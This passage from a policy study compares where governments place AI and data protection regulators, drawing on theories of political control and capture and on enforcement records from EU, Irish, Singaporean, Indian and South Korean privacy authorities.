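### Control by politicians

Politicians have reason to think about an agency's structure before it starts work, because its decisions are hard to undo afterwards. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) explains why with a simple case in which the House, the Senate and the president agree on a policy, but the agency carries out a different one. If any of the three prefers the agency's version, it can block a law that would restore the original deal. Even if all three dislike what the agency did, they bargain from a new starting point and will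 probably not return to their first agreement.

The coalition that passes a law therefore tries to build its preferences into the agency in advance. It can divide authority between agencies, impose slow procedures that give politicians time to react, or decide who has the burden of proof. McCubbins and colleagues point out that a drugmaker had to show that a drug was safe before selling it, while a regulator who wanted a chemical off the market had to show that it was dangerous. Funding also matters, because an agency that can afford its own research depends less on information from well-organized groups.

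Placement is another of these tools. A minister who can dismiss a regulator's head can strengthen or weaken enforcement without a new law. Elena Kagan, in a *Harvard Law Review* article on "presidential administration", argued that closer control by the president can serve pro-regulatory aims. The theory therefore predicts that enforcement by a body near the top of government will vary with the views of whoever is in office, and its average level could be high or low.

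The evidence for control through procedure is mixed. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined a reform of how Medicare, a US public health insurance program, pays doctors. If Congress had successfully stacked the process in favor of the doctors it meant to help, the agency should have responded mainly to them, but it responded more to the doctors who expected their fees to fall. Congress may have had influence by other routes, but its consultation procedure did not work as the theory predicts.

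### Influence by industry

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few large firms with a great deal at stake can organize more easily than millions of people who each stand to lose a little. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), set a stricter test for capture, which requires showing that policy moved away from the public interest and that the industry intended this and worked for it. Lenient decisions alone don't meet that test, since an overworked or cautious regulator may also be lenient.

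Laffont and colleagues add that an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, which in their model means that the industry knows much more than the legislature does. By this account, AI developers are well placed, because they know far more about their own models than any parliament does. Moving the regulator from the industry ministry to the interior ministry would not remove that advantage. Independent tests and a legal right to demand documents would do more to reduce it.

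Still, an industry ministry may offer firms easier access. Its officials regularly meet companies to discuss grants, exports and investment, and firms can complain about an inspector at the same meetings. It is unclear whether this access changes decisions, and the bank examination study is a reason for caution because it did not find that hopes of a job in banking explained leniency.

### The outlook of the office

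Where a regulator is placed could also change what its officials notice, even without orders or lobbying. Officials can't attend to everything, so they concentrate on the problems their unit expects them to handle. In *Political Leadership and Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Egeberg and Trondal (2009) tested a version of this idea with surveys of Norwegian officials from 1986, 1996 and 2006. They compared officials in ministries with officials in agencies that were organizationally separate but still under a minister.

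In 2006, 89% of ministry officials and 67% of agency officials said signals from political leaders were important in their work. More agency officials (77%) than ministry officials (67%) said the same of signals from users, clients and other affected parties. Almost everyone in both groups valued professional considerations.

Ministry officials paid more attention to politicians than agency officials did, even when both did similarly political work. Among those who spent much of their time on laws, regulations and agreements, the figures were 96% in ministries and 76% in agencies. The gap also remained when Egeberg and Trondal compared people of similar rank, or people whose fields attracted a similar amount of public debate. However, agency officials paid more attention to the minister when the parent ministry had more staff capacity in their area. The overall gap narrowed from 37 percentage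 points in 1986 to 22 in 2006.

These surveys are large, with 1,874 ministry officials and 1,452 agency officials in the last round, but they record officials' stated priorities, not their actions. Two other limits matter more for AI oversight. The surveys compare ministries with agencies, so they cannot show whether an inspector in a science ministry behaves differently from one in an industry ministry. And the "affected parties" whom agency officials listen to may include the firms they regulate, so distance from ministers does not necessarily mean stricter enforcement.

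Egeberg and Stigen found in *Explaining government bureaucrats’ behaviour* that officials' position, education and earlier jobs mattered for their behavior, but their political attitudes did not. The effect of position did not depend on officials spending years absorbing an organization's culture. If these findings hold for regulators, moving a regulator to another ministry should change its officials' priorities fairly soon, even if the same people keep their jobs. In that case, a government could also change a regulator's outlook without moving it, by hiring people with different backgrounds.

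### What a regulator can lose by moving

Governments quite often deal with conflicting goals by giving them to different bodies. The US immigration service both helped immigrants with their applications and enforced the law against them, and in 2002 Congress split it into three agencies. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) supports the worry about combining conflicting goals in one agency, since it finds that federal agencies with more programs perform worse.

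Biber still expects splitting goals between agencies to be of limited use, because many goals cannot be separated. In Biber's example, it would be silly to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land. They would need another agency to coordinate them, and that agency would face the same conflict. AI presents some of the same difficulty. A government deciding whether to buy a model for its hospitals has to consider cost, usefulness and safety together, and an outside safety regulator may hear about the purchase only after the ministry has signed the contract.

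Separation can also leave a regulator short of expertise and political support. If the science ministry employs most of the government's machine learning specialists, a new regulator has to borrow or compete for them. A minister can defend a safety budget in cabinet, while the head of an independent body usually has to ask someone else to.

Governments can protect a neglected goal without moving it to another agency. Biber describes work by DeShazo and Freeman on agencies that lobby inside government. One agency comments on another's plans, but the comments have little or no legal force, so it relies on persuasion and political pressure. Some agencies have stronger powers over others. The US Fish and Wildlife Service, for example, reviews other agencies' actions to make sure they do not drive endangered species to extinction, and private citizens can sue to enforce the requirement. This is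 more effective than commenting, but it leads to a lot of litigation.

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 worked partly by changing whom federal agencies hired. It required them to study the environmental effects of their major projects, and by 2002 they were producing about 500 full statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year. Agencies such as the Army Corps of Engineers had to hire environmental specialists to write them, and Biber cites evidence that these specialists changed how decisions were made. A similar rule could require an industry ministry to publish a safety assessment before it subsidizes an AI developer. The ministry would have to employ people who could write one, and they might influence its other decisions.

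Legal powers and money could easily matter more than any of this, since a move does not by itself give a body either one.

### Governments choose the home

Governments may choose a regulator's parent ministry to suit the enforcement they want, and this is still the hardest problem for any comparison. McCubbins and colleagues argue that an agency's structure is meant to reproduce the political pressures at the time the law passed. If they are right, those pressures shape both structure and enforcement.

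Independent regulators can enforce a law more strictly than ministries even if placement has no effect, because governments that want strict enforcement may be more likely to choose an independent regulator. In an invented example, twenty governments pass the same AI law. Ten want strict enforcement, and eight of those choose an independent regulator. The other ten want light enforcement, and only two of them choose one. The remaining ten governments use a ministry. Every body does what its government wants, so the strict ones act on 60% of violations and the lenient ones on 20%. The independent regulators then act on an average of 52% of violations, and the ministries on 28%. A researcher who compared the two groups would find a gap of 24 percentage points and might wrongly recommend independence to every government.

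The bias can also go the other way. In a 1989 chapter on the politics of bureaucratic structure, Terry Moe argues that today's winners may lose the next election, so they want to give their agency a "safe location" and protect it from later interference, according to the student notes in Wikisum's *Moe*. Their opponents usually have enough power to demand something in return, and they ask for procedures that make the agency slower and easier to challenge. An independent regulator may therefore start with a small budget and many appeal rights. If it enforces weakly, the cause may be this compromise rather than its independence.

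Researchers can reduce the problem by studying bodies that moved for reasons unrelated to enforcement, such as a general reorganization of ministries after an election. They still have to check whether the law, the budget or the leadership changed at the same time.

### The case for and against each home

**Industry ministries** know the firms and often control grants that the firms want, which gives officials leverage even where they have none under the law. An industry minister who supports a safety rule may also persuade colleagues who would dismiss the same proposal from an environment minister. But the multitask problem should be worst in industry ministries, because they exist to produce investment and jobs, which are easy to count. Officials can put these goals ahead of enforcement without being corrupt.

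**Digital ministries** have lawyers and technical staff who know how large technology companies operate. But the minister usually also has digital growth targets, and may fund AI startups from the same program as the safety institute, as India's does.

A **science ministry** is probably the easiest place to hire researchers and fund long studies of how models fail. Their work could make harm more visible and so raise q in the example above. But the ministry's officials are used to treating companies and laboratories as partners, and may have little practice collecting evidence for a penalty. The ministry can also have strong commercial aims, as in South Korea.

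**Security bodies** can handle secret intelligence about weapons or cyberattacks, and their staff are used to working on disasters that may never happen. They are a good choice if the main danger is a hostile state or a criminal group. However, they may neglect harms outside security, such as a faulty system that denies people benefits. Biber's argument applies here too, because security is the easy goal and everything else is secondary. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether these bodies enforce the rules.

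At the **center of government**, a safety body can get quick decisions and overrule ministries that disagree. Kagan's argument is the best one for this placement, provided that the head of government wants strict rules. The same closeness lets the next head of government relax them quickly. Biber also notes that direct control takes up the time senior politicians meant to save by delegating. A prime minister's office may lose interest in AI as soon as there is a budget crisis.

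An **independent regulator** protects best against a minister who wants a particular company left alone, and it can hire and promote people for enforcement work. But it may lack allies in cabinet, and the Norwegian surveys suggest that its staff could pay more attention to the firms and less to the minister. "Independent" covers a wide range of arrangements. Selin (2013), in *What Makes an Agency Independent?*, collected data on 50 structural features of 321 US federal agencies because labels such as "independent commission" hid so many differences.

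### What each theory predicts

The theories can all explain why a regulator in an industry ministry is lenient. They differ more in their predictions about timing, which firms benefit, and what happens after the regulator moves to another ministry.

| Theory | What we should observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort follows visible results | Enforcement rises after a body loses its promotional duty, most of all in inspections that nobody requested. It also rises when harm becomes easier to see. | Enforcement stays the same after separation, with powers and budget unchanged. |
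| Political control | Enforcement changes when ministers change, most of all in bodies that they can direct. | Governments with opposite views get the same enforcement from a body they control. |
| Capture | Firms with the most influence or private information get lenient treatment, before and after a move. | Similar violations bring similar penalties whatever the firm's influence. |
| Organizational outlook | Officials' priorities change soon after a move, even with the same staff and law. | Priorities change only when new people arrive, or never. |
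| Governments choose homes that suit their aims | Enforcement changes before the move, or only together with new powers and money. | A body that moved for unrelated reasons becomes stricter or more lenient. |

Some of these observations would fit more than one theory. If a regulator leaves an industry ministry and becomes stricter, its officials may have stopped spending time on promotion, or they may have started to see their job differently. A body that moves but keeps its promotional duty would help distinguish these explanations, since the outlook theory predicts a change in enforcement and the multitask theory predicts one only if the new ministry gives promotion a different weight. A body that loses the duty but stays where it is would also help.

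A regulator may take longer over a case against a large company because the company has influence, or because it has good lawyers and a complicated product. Long investigations of large companies are therefore weak evidence of capture. It would be stronger evidence if the regulator's leaders met the company and then repeatedly refused to impose a penalty that its investigators had recommended.

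## Data protection authorities compared across countries

Data protection authorities (DPAs) are the closest thing researchers have to a large sample of regulators with the same job. Thirty European countries enforce one privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. The law allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. DPAs can also demand information and order a company to stop using personal data. Many of their decisions are public, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national authorities sit, collects yearly figures.

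These shared powers remove one of the main obstacles to a fair comparison. But the same law requires every DPA to be independent of the government, so no EU country can put its DPA inside an industry ministry. The sample therefore provides no direct evidence of how such placement would affect enforcement, though it can show how much enforcement varies among regulators that are all legally independent.

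### The independence rule and three court cases

Article 52 of the GDPR requires data protection authorities to have "complete independence" and bars them from taking instructions. It also requires the government to give each authority enough people, money and premises, let it choose its own staff, and publish a separate budget for it, though the money can come from the general state budget. Members serve at least four years, and a government can remove them early only for serious misconduct or because they no longer qualify for the post.

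The phrase "complete independence" comes from a 1995 directive, and the EU's Court of Justice explained in three cases against national governments what the phrase rules out.

The first case concerned Germany, where state governments oversaw the authorities that supervised private companies. The German government argued that this oversight only ensured that the authorities acted lawfully. The CJEU rejected the argument in March 2010. The EU institutions' own privacy regulator explained that a DPA must be free of direct and indirect outside influence and must not be part of the government, which may itself have an interest in a case (EDPS, 2010). One of the Court's reasons was that a state government might favor companies that are important to the regional economy, which is close to the worry about promotional mandates.

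In Austria, the DPA was tied to the Federal Chancellery, the office of the head of government. SCL's *Austria Data Protection Fail* lists the three faults the Court found in October 2012. The DPA's managing member was a federal official under supervision, its office was part of the Chancellery's departments, and the Chancellor had a right to information about its work. Bloomberg Law's *The Independence of EU Data Protection Authorities* reports that Austria had read the German ruling narrowly and denied that a DPA had to be organizationally separate. The Court disagreed, but it allowed a DPA's funding to come under a ministry's budget as long as this did not compromise the DPA's independence.

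Hungary replaced its data protection supervisor with a new authority and ended the supervisor's term early. The Court ruled against Hungary in April 2014. Peers (2014) connects this case to the Austrian one through "prior compliance", in which officials do what the government wants before anyone asks. An official who could lose the job early, or whose boss works for the Chancellor, has a reason to comply in this way.

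The Court treated a risk of influence as enough to rule against Germany, Austria and Hungary, and did not examine whether their authorities had enforced the law weakly. The rulings are therefore not evidence of how an authority's placement affects enforcement.

Germany and Austria had to restructure their data protection authorities (DPAs) because they lost in court, not because a new government wanted stricter enforcement. Comparing enforcement before and after the restructuring would therefore avoid much of the usual problem that governments choose a regulator's home to suit their aims. Researchers would have to count inspections and orders rather than fines, because many DPAs could not impose serious fines before the GDPR, according to *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025).

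### Formal and actual independence

Legal protection only helps if politicians respect it. Gilardi (2005) compared the protection that 17 West European countries gave regulators in seven sectors in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, and tested two possible reasons for granting it. Governments may want to convince investors that a policy will last, or they may expect to lose power and want to stop their successors from reversing it.

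Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used the same countries and sectors to test whether the protection works. Their sample has 87 agencies, including financial, energy, telecoms and environmental regulators but no DPAs. Nobody can observe political pressure directly, so they looked at what happened to 321 agency heads. They used two measures:

- how quickly an agency's heads turn over
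- how often a new head arrives within six months of a change of government

An agency counts as more independent if its head stays in office through several governments. This measure is rough because heads also leave to retire or take better jobs.

Formal independence predicted actual independence, but the effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence (0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1) raised actual independence by about 0.2, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.82. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, raised it by about 0.5. The Greek and German financial regulators differed by almost 2.25 in actual independence. Moving an agency from the bottom of the formal scale to the top would close less than half of that gap, according to these estimates.

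The result also depends on the statistical controls. Without them, formal independence has almost no correlation with actual independence (0.03). It appears to matter only after controlling for other differences between countries, such as the rule of law. One possible reason is that governments that investors do not trust have the most to gain from writing strong protection into law. The estimates also weaken if the window for a new head to arrive is nine or twelve months instead of six.

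Hanretty and Koop scored each agency on the political importance of the ministry it was linked to, and found no effect (coefficient 0.004, standard error 0.021). But a finance ministry and an industry ministry can be equally important to politicians, so this score cannot show whether a ministry that promotes the industry behaves differently.

Another drawback of general independence scores is that two agencies with the same score could differ in who appoints their head and who controls their budget, both of which are central to placement. Hanretty and Koop left appointment of the head out of their scale because it did not fit with the other items. They kept budget control, but it added very little.

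An agency that politicians leave alone may also enforce weakly. Hanretty and Koop mention the political scientist Martino Maggetti's argument that an agency cannot serve two masters, so one that depends little on politicians may depend more on the firms it regulates. In some cases, political pressure also clearly followed strict enforcement. Portugal's government did not reappoint Abel Mateus as chairman of its competition authority after disputes with ministers over aggressive action against former state-owned utilities.

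### Money, experts and the authorities' own plans

*Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR* is based on interviews and a survey of 18 data protection authorities, 17 national ones and Hamburg's. Four of the survey's yes-or-no questions cover how widely an authority looks for violations, such as whether it opens investigations without a complaint. Another four cover how readily it punishes, such as whether it gives companies a second chance before fining them. The study then compares the answers from 15 of the authorities with what those authorities did in 2019 and 2020.

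The authorities' answers often did not match their actions. About half described a strict approach, but nine of the 15 investigated a third or fewer of their complaints, and 11 imposed a fine in less than half of the cases that ended in an enforcement measure.

To explain the differences, the study looked at four conditions: whether the authority said it had enough resources, how many technical experts it employed, how much newspapers wrote about data protection, and whether fines paid for part of its budget. It used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which searches small samples for combinations of conditions that usually occur with an outcome but does not estimate the size of any effect.

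The French, Polish and British authorities reported having many experts and enough resources, and they looked widely for violations. The Belgian, Czech, Dutch, Romanian and Slovak authorities planned to look just as widely but lacked the money or the experts, and mostly failed to do so. Newspaper coverage had no clear connection with enforcement.

Only the DPAs of Bulgaria, Hamburg and Slovakia had high rates of both investigating and fining. Bulgaria's DPA described a fairly lenient approach, yet its investigations came to 74% of its complaints and it chose a fine in 77% of its enforcement measures. Its budget draws on the fines it imposes, as do those of Hamburg and Slovakia, according to a note in the study. Three cases are too few to establish a cause, and the study's main analysis contradicts the note by treating Slovakia's budget as independent of fines. Still, the pattern is what Holmstrom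 and Milgrom's theory would predict, since an agency that keeps its fines is rewarded for something easy to count.

None of this work tests the effect of a DPA's parent ministry, and there appears to be no good study that isolates it. The evidence is strongest that the rule of law affects a DPA's independence, and that money and technical staff affect its enforcement. A government could change a DPA's budget and technical staff without moving it to another ministry.

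### Fines in six countries

The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number and value of fines in each of the 30 countries, which total 2,161 fines worth €1.161 billion. This table shows six of the countries. Each average is the total value of a country's fines divided by the number of fines.

| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
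| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
| Netherlands | 4 | €1.2 million | €301,000 |
| Slovakia | 542 | €0.5 million | €865 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |

France and Ireland account for 88% of the total value of fines but only 4% of the number issued. Slovakia, with about as many inhabitants as Ireland, issued 135 times as many fines, but its 542 fines totaled less than a thousandth of the value of Ireland's. Ireland would rank first by value but near the bottom by number.

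Ranking authorities by the share of cases that end in a fine gives yet another order. *Data Protection Day*, by the privacy group noyb, uses EDPB statistics to calculate that the share across EU authorities is 1.3%. PPC Land's *GDPR enforcement data shows low fine rates across European authorities* breaks this down by country. Slovakia has the highest rate at 6.84%, followed by Bulgaria at 4.19%. France is at 0.10% and the Netherlands at 0.03%. Some of this gap may come from how each authority defines a case, because one that logs every email from the public will have a low rate. But differing definitions are unlikely to fully explain why Slovakia's rate is more than 200 times that of the Netherlands.

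All of these authorities are legally independent and apply the same law, so the choice between a ministry and an independent body does not explain the gap between them. Since independent regulators can differ this much, a difference between one AI regulator in a ministry and one independent AI regulator may not be due to placement.

Bigger budgets do not reliably bring more fines either. The Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years, but in 2023 it imposed €1.98 million in fines on a budget of almost €37 million. noyb argues that strong enforcement could have covered the difference, but that depends on companies paying their fines. Ireland has collected about half of one percent of what it has imposed, so a treasury that counted on such fines could wait years for the money. Judging authorities by revenue would also make one that persuades companies to comply early look like a failure.

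Compliance matters most, and fines are a poor guide to it. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) examined the notices that ask website visitors for permission to track them. Denmark, France and Austria have consistently been among the countries with the highest compliance, while Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovenia are at the lower end. Yet Denmark reported two fines in 2025, totalling €13,300, and Bulgaria reported 81. Denmark's number is low partly because courts set the fines there.

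The cookie study found higher compliance where DPAs were active, though other factors mattered too. It also found that enforcement in one country can improve compliance in another, because many websites use the same outside companies for their cookie banners. It cites Slovakia as a country that benefited in this way despite an inactive DPA. Yet Slovakia's DPA has issued 542 fines, the most in Europe, which suggests that an authority may issue many small fines and still leave a whole area of the law unenforced.

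### Fines per staff member

Dividing fines by staff should help in comparing authorities, because a larger one can be expected to do more. The *2021 DPA report* by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, counted 3,014 full-time staff at the EU's DPAs, of whom 9.7% were technology specialists. The table below divides the 2025 fines by this older staff figure and assumes that 200 of the staff worked in Ireland. The results are approximate and probably too high, since many authorities have grown.

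| | Fines per 100 staff | Fines imposed per staff member |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 72 | €385,000 |
| All countries except Ireland | 77 | €224,000 |
| Ireland | 2 | €2.65 million |
| Ireland without the TikTok decision | 1.5 | €3,900 |

Leaving out Ireland lowers the average amount fined per staff member by 42% and slightly raises the number of fines per 100 staff. The assumed number of Irish staff hardly affects this. The average amount per staff member in the other countries would be €216,000 if Ireland had 100 staff and €232,000 if it had 300.

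The last row is the most useful. The €530 million fine on TikTok makes Irish staff look about twelve times as productive as their colleagues elsewhere, but without it they look far less productive than almost all of them. The number of fines is a more stable measure, but it gives a two-year investigation of a global company the same weight as a penalty for a badly placed camera.

Even the total value of GDPR fines is uncertain. DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026) puts fines from May 2018 to January 2026 at €7.1 billion, while the tracker in PPC Land's *EDPB 2025 annual report* (2026) gives about €4.2 billion.

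### Ireland

Ireland has so many large cases because of the GDPR's "one-stop shop". A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the DPA of the country where it has its main European office, and for Meta, TikTok and many other technology companies that is Ireland. The process has four steps:

1. The lead authority investigates and writes a draft decision.
2. The other authorities concerned can raise objections.
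3. If the lead authority does not accept them, the dispute goes to the EDPB, which can issue a binding decision.
4. The lead authority adopts its final decision on that basis.

Critics have accused the Irish Data Protection Commission of being slow and soft. In 2021, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) reported that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were still undecided. ICCL's later report, *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023), found that other authorities had overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions in EU cases by majority vote and demanded tougher action. Only one other country had lost such a vote, and it had lost one.

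Two cases show how large the EDPB's changes to Ireland's proposed penalties could be. In December 2020, Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, but the final fine, after the EDPB's decision in 2021, was €225 million. In July 2022, Ireland proposed to order Meta to suspend transfers of personal data to the United States, with no fine. The EDPB required one in 2023, and the resulting €1.2 billion fine, which the Irish regulator did not want, makes up about 30% of the total Ireland has ever imposed.

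The regulator said that the suspension order was enough in Meta's case and that adding a fine would be disproportionate. This view has some basis, because an order to stop moving data could cost Meta more than most fines, though it would not appear in a table of fines. The regulator also sued the EDPB over three other cases, arguing that the EDPB had exceeded its powers by telling an independent authority to open new investigations. The EU's General Court dismissed all three actions in January 2025.

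The overruled decisions are better evidence of leniency than the fines. When the other authorities vote on an Irish draft, they judge the same company, facts and law, much as state and federal examiners took turns examining the same American banks, so differences in how serious each country's violations are don't distort the comparison. The overruled decisions support the view that Ireland was more lenient than its peers until 2023. However, the 75% comes from a small number of decisions, and the other authorities did not have to defend a larger fine in an Irish court.

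The disputes have recently stopped. The EDPB adopted no binding decisions in 2025, for the second year in a row, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. The EDPB sees this as progress toward consensus. Ireland may have become stricter, or its peers may have grown tired of objecting. The TikTok fine supports the first explanation, because Ireland imposed €530 million without a binding decision forcing it to. New procedural rules with deadlines will apply from April 2027 and may reduce the delays.

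The reasons for Ireland's leniency are less clear. Its regulator is not part of a ministry and has no duty to promote the technology industry. But these companies employ many people and pay a great deal of tax in Ireland, and the study of bank examiners found that supervisors were more lenient when the local economy was weak. If similar economic concerns influenced the Irish regulator, its legal independence did not prevent this. The regulator may also have been overworked, since a small country's agency had to take on some of the world's richest companies, or it may have been wary of losing in court. The evidence does not distinguish among these explanations.

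For AI, the more practical lesson may be that it matters which country enforces the rules. The EU's AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for enforcing its rules on general-purpose models, so no single host country can delay those cases.

### Singapore and India

Some countries outside the EU have placed their data protection authority under a ministry, which EU law forbids. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission has been part of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, an agency under the digital ministry, since 2016. The agency must both develop and regulate the technology and media industries, and it also funds the country's AI safety institute. Singapore has still enforced its privacy law, so a duty to promote industry does not make enforcement impossible.

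Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission publishes its decisions and regularly fines companies. Its best-known case followed the theft of 1.5 million patients' records from SingHealth, a public healthcare group. In January 2019, the commission fined SingHealth S$250,000 and the group's technology provider S$750,000, when the law capped fines at S$1 million per organization.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because both organizations belonged to the public healthcare system, and neither was the kind of company that the agency tries to attract to Singapore. A better test would be how the agency treats a large foreign technology firm that is deciding where to invest. The law has also changed since then, and the maximum fine for larger companies is now 10% of their turnover in Singapore if that is more than S$1 million. Fines from before and after the change are not comparable, and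 comparing either with European fines would mix the effect of the parent agency with that of a different law.

India gives the government even more control. Its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 provides for a Data Protection Board that can impose penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees for a single breach. The Act describes the board as independent, but the central government appoints its members. The electronics and IT ministry, which also runs India's support program for AI startups, is responsible for the law. Board members serve two-year terms and can be reappointed, so any who want to stay will soon need the government's approval. The EU's Court of Justice objected to Hungary's treatment of its data protection supervisor because it created this kind of pressure.

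The Indian board could become a useful case because its members serve short terms, its ministry promotes the industry, and it can impose large penalties. It is too early to judge its enforcement because the government's November 2025 rules gave companies 18 months before most of their duties began. Once the board has made decisions, a good first check would be whether it treats companies that receive government support differently from others that broke the same rule. This would keep the comparison within one country and one law, unlike the comparisons between countries.

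## Data protection bodies that changed home or mandate

Following one regulator through a change is a better way to see the effect of a parent ministry than comparing countries, because its courts, its economy and most of the companies it supervises stay the same. Europe's privacy authorities differ so much in how often they fine that a comparison between countries would probably hide the effect. South Korea, Brazil and the United Kingdom have all changed the home or duties of their privacy regulators since 2020.

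### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Suppose a regulator's yearly enforcement has three parts. One part, c, depends on the country and stays fixed. Another, h, is the effect of having an independent home. The last, t, is everything that varies from year to year, such as the number of breaches. Comparing an independent regulator in country 1 with a ministry in country 2 gives

h + (c₁ − c₂) + (t₁ − t₂)

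Comparing one regulator before and after it left a ministry gives

h + (t_after − t_before)

Comparing a data protection body's caseload before and after it becomes independent removes the effect of fixed differences between bodies. In an invented example, independence adds 5 cases a year to the 50 that one body would otherwise handle, while a second body, which is not independent, handles 20. If other influences stay the same, comparing the two bodies gives a gap of 35 cases, 30 of which have nothing to do with independence. Comparing the first body before and after the change gives a gap of 5.

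Other influences on enforcement rarely stay the same when a regulator moves, because a move often comes with a new law or a new head, and hackers may steal more data that year. Cases can also be slow. Brazil's authority took an average of 609 days over the sanction cases it finished in 2024, so many decisions in the first year after a move would come from cases that began before it. A researcher can remove some of these effects by finding a similar regulator that did not move and subtracting its change over the same years.

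The main changes in the three countries were:

| | Home | Mandate | Powers | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 2020: one commission took over from two other bodies | 2020: the law began to allow more use of data | 2023 and 2026: higher maximum fines | 37% budget increase proposed for 2027 |
| Brazil | 2022: left the Presidency; 2023: linked to the Justice Ministry; 2025: became a full agency | 2025: children's safety online | 2023: rules for calculating fines | 413 new posts, to be filled from 2026 |
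| United Kingdom | 2023 and 2026: new sponsoring department | 2025: innovation and competition | 2026: higher maximum fines for unlawful marketing | 2025: the fees that fund the regulator rose by about 30% |

### South Korea's move in 2020

Until August 2020, South Korea divided privacy enforcement by type of target. The interior ministry supervised public bodies and offline businesses, and the communications commission supervised online businesses. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) deliberated and passed resolutions. Jeon, Noh and Rhee (2022), in *An Analysis of the Publication of Administrative Penalties*, describe how a package of data laws then made the PIPC a central government agency under the prime minister and gave it the privacy powers of the other two bodies. The same package made the law, which had concentrated on protecting data, somewhat more business-friendly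 by allowing more use of data.

The new commission issued 106 sanctions in its first year, including 12 fines worth 6.97 billion won (about $6 million) and 46 smaller penalties (Jo, *Personal Information Commission, 106 Sanctions in First Year Since Launch*). Comparable totals for the years before the move are hard to assemble because several bodies held the powers. The commission's own caseload rose from 419 in 2019 to 502 in 2020 (Koo, 2021, *20% Increase in Agenda Processing Cases" Personal Information Commission Publishes Annual Report*), but it had a different job for most of that time. Two older cases suggest that fines used to be small. The communications commission fined the telecoms company KT 70 million won and the software company ESTsoft 112 million won, and the Supreme Court canceled both fines. The new commission then imposed them again at a lower total of 148 million won (Koo,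 2021).

The best evidence that the move mattered comes from public bodies. In 2021, the commission inspected 20 of them and found violations at 19. It penalized three local governments and two education offices, and Jeon and colleagues note that these were the first such penalties since the privacy law passed in 2011. The amounts were small, totaling 93.6 million won for all 19 bodies, or about 5 million won each. But the interior ministry had not penalized any local government in the nine years it was responsible for these bodies.

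In May 2026, the commission fined the interior ministry 273 million won over leaks from Government24, a website for public services, according to Asia Economy's *Government24 Personal Data Leak Caused by Negligence*. Under the old arrangement, the ministry would have been judging its own conduct. The law is still lenient towards public bodies. Yoo (2026) explains in *Disparity in Data Breach Fines* that the maximum fine for a body without revenue is 2 billion won, and that the largest fine on a public body for a breach since 2021 was 703 million won.

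### Separating the move from the higher maximum

South Korea's largest fines are much harder to attribute to the move, because the legal maximum changed three years later. It used to be 3% of the revenue related to the violation. Since 2023, it has been 3% of total revenue, excluding any revenue the company can prove is unrelated. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) reports that fines have been increasing as a result.

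A hypothetical company has revenue of 10 trillion won, of which 2 trillion is related to a violation. Under the old rule, its maximum fine would be 60 billion won. Under the new rule, if it proves that 5 trillion won is unrelated, the maximum would be 150 billion, based on the remaining 5 trillion. A commission that always imposes half the maximum would raise its fine from 30 billion to 75 billion won without becoming stricter.

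| Period | Maximum in force | Fines imposed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 to July 2021 | 3% of related revenue | 12, worth 7.0 billion won |
| 2022, Google and Meta only | 3% of related revenue | 2, worth 100 billion won |
| 2024 | 3% of total revenue, less what the company proves unrelated | About 60 billion won, with smaller penalties |
| 2025 | As in 2024 | 40, worth 167.7 billion won |
| 2025 without SK Telecom | As in 2024 | 39, worth 32.9 billion won |
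| June 2026, Coupang only | As in 2024 | 624.7 billion won |

The fines on Google (69.2 billion won) and Meta (30.8 billion won) are the most informative because they came after the move but before the maximum fine rose, so the higher maximum cannot explain them. The commission found that both companies had collected data about people's online behavior for advertising without valid consent. Google had preselected consent and hidden the alternatives behind a "more options" button, while Meta showed 694 lines of terms in a window that displayed five at a time. A Seoul court upheld both fines in January 2025, according to KIDI (2025). The move might explain the fines, but the communications commission could also have reached the same result if it had kept the job, since regulators in many countries were turning to online advertising at the time.

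SK Telecom's fine of 134.8 billion won for a leak of SIM card data made up 80% of the 2025 total. Asia Economy's *Personal Information Leaks Surge 46% Last Year... Fines Soar 2.7 Times* (2026) also says breach reports rose from 307 to 447. Without SK Telecom, fines would have fallen by almost half in a year with many more breaches. That comparison is a little unfair, because the 2024 total would also shrink without its largest case, but the record 2025 total is still weak evidence that the commission became stricter.

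In June 2026, the commission set a new record by fining the online retailer Coupang 624.7 billion won (about $409 million) after a leak exposed the data of some 37.5 million users. The commission blamed poor management of authentication keys and lax access controls, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *S Korea hits Coupang with record fine over e-commerce data leak*. Lee (2026) notes in *Coupang's record privacy fine sparks proportionality debate, investment concerns* that the fine was more than four times SK Telecom's.

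Some American officials and lawmakers questioned whether South Korea had been fair to Coupang, which is incorporated in the United States. In November, a Seoul court rejected the company's request for an injunction against the part of the fine related to the breach, 423 billion won, according to The Korea Times' *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine* (2026). The commission that imposed the fine, which is under the prime minister, has so far kept to its decision despite diplomatic friction.

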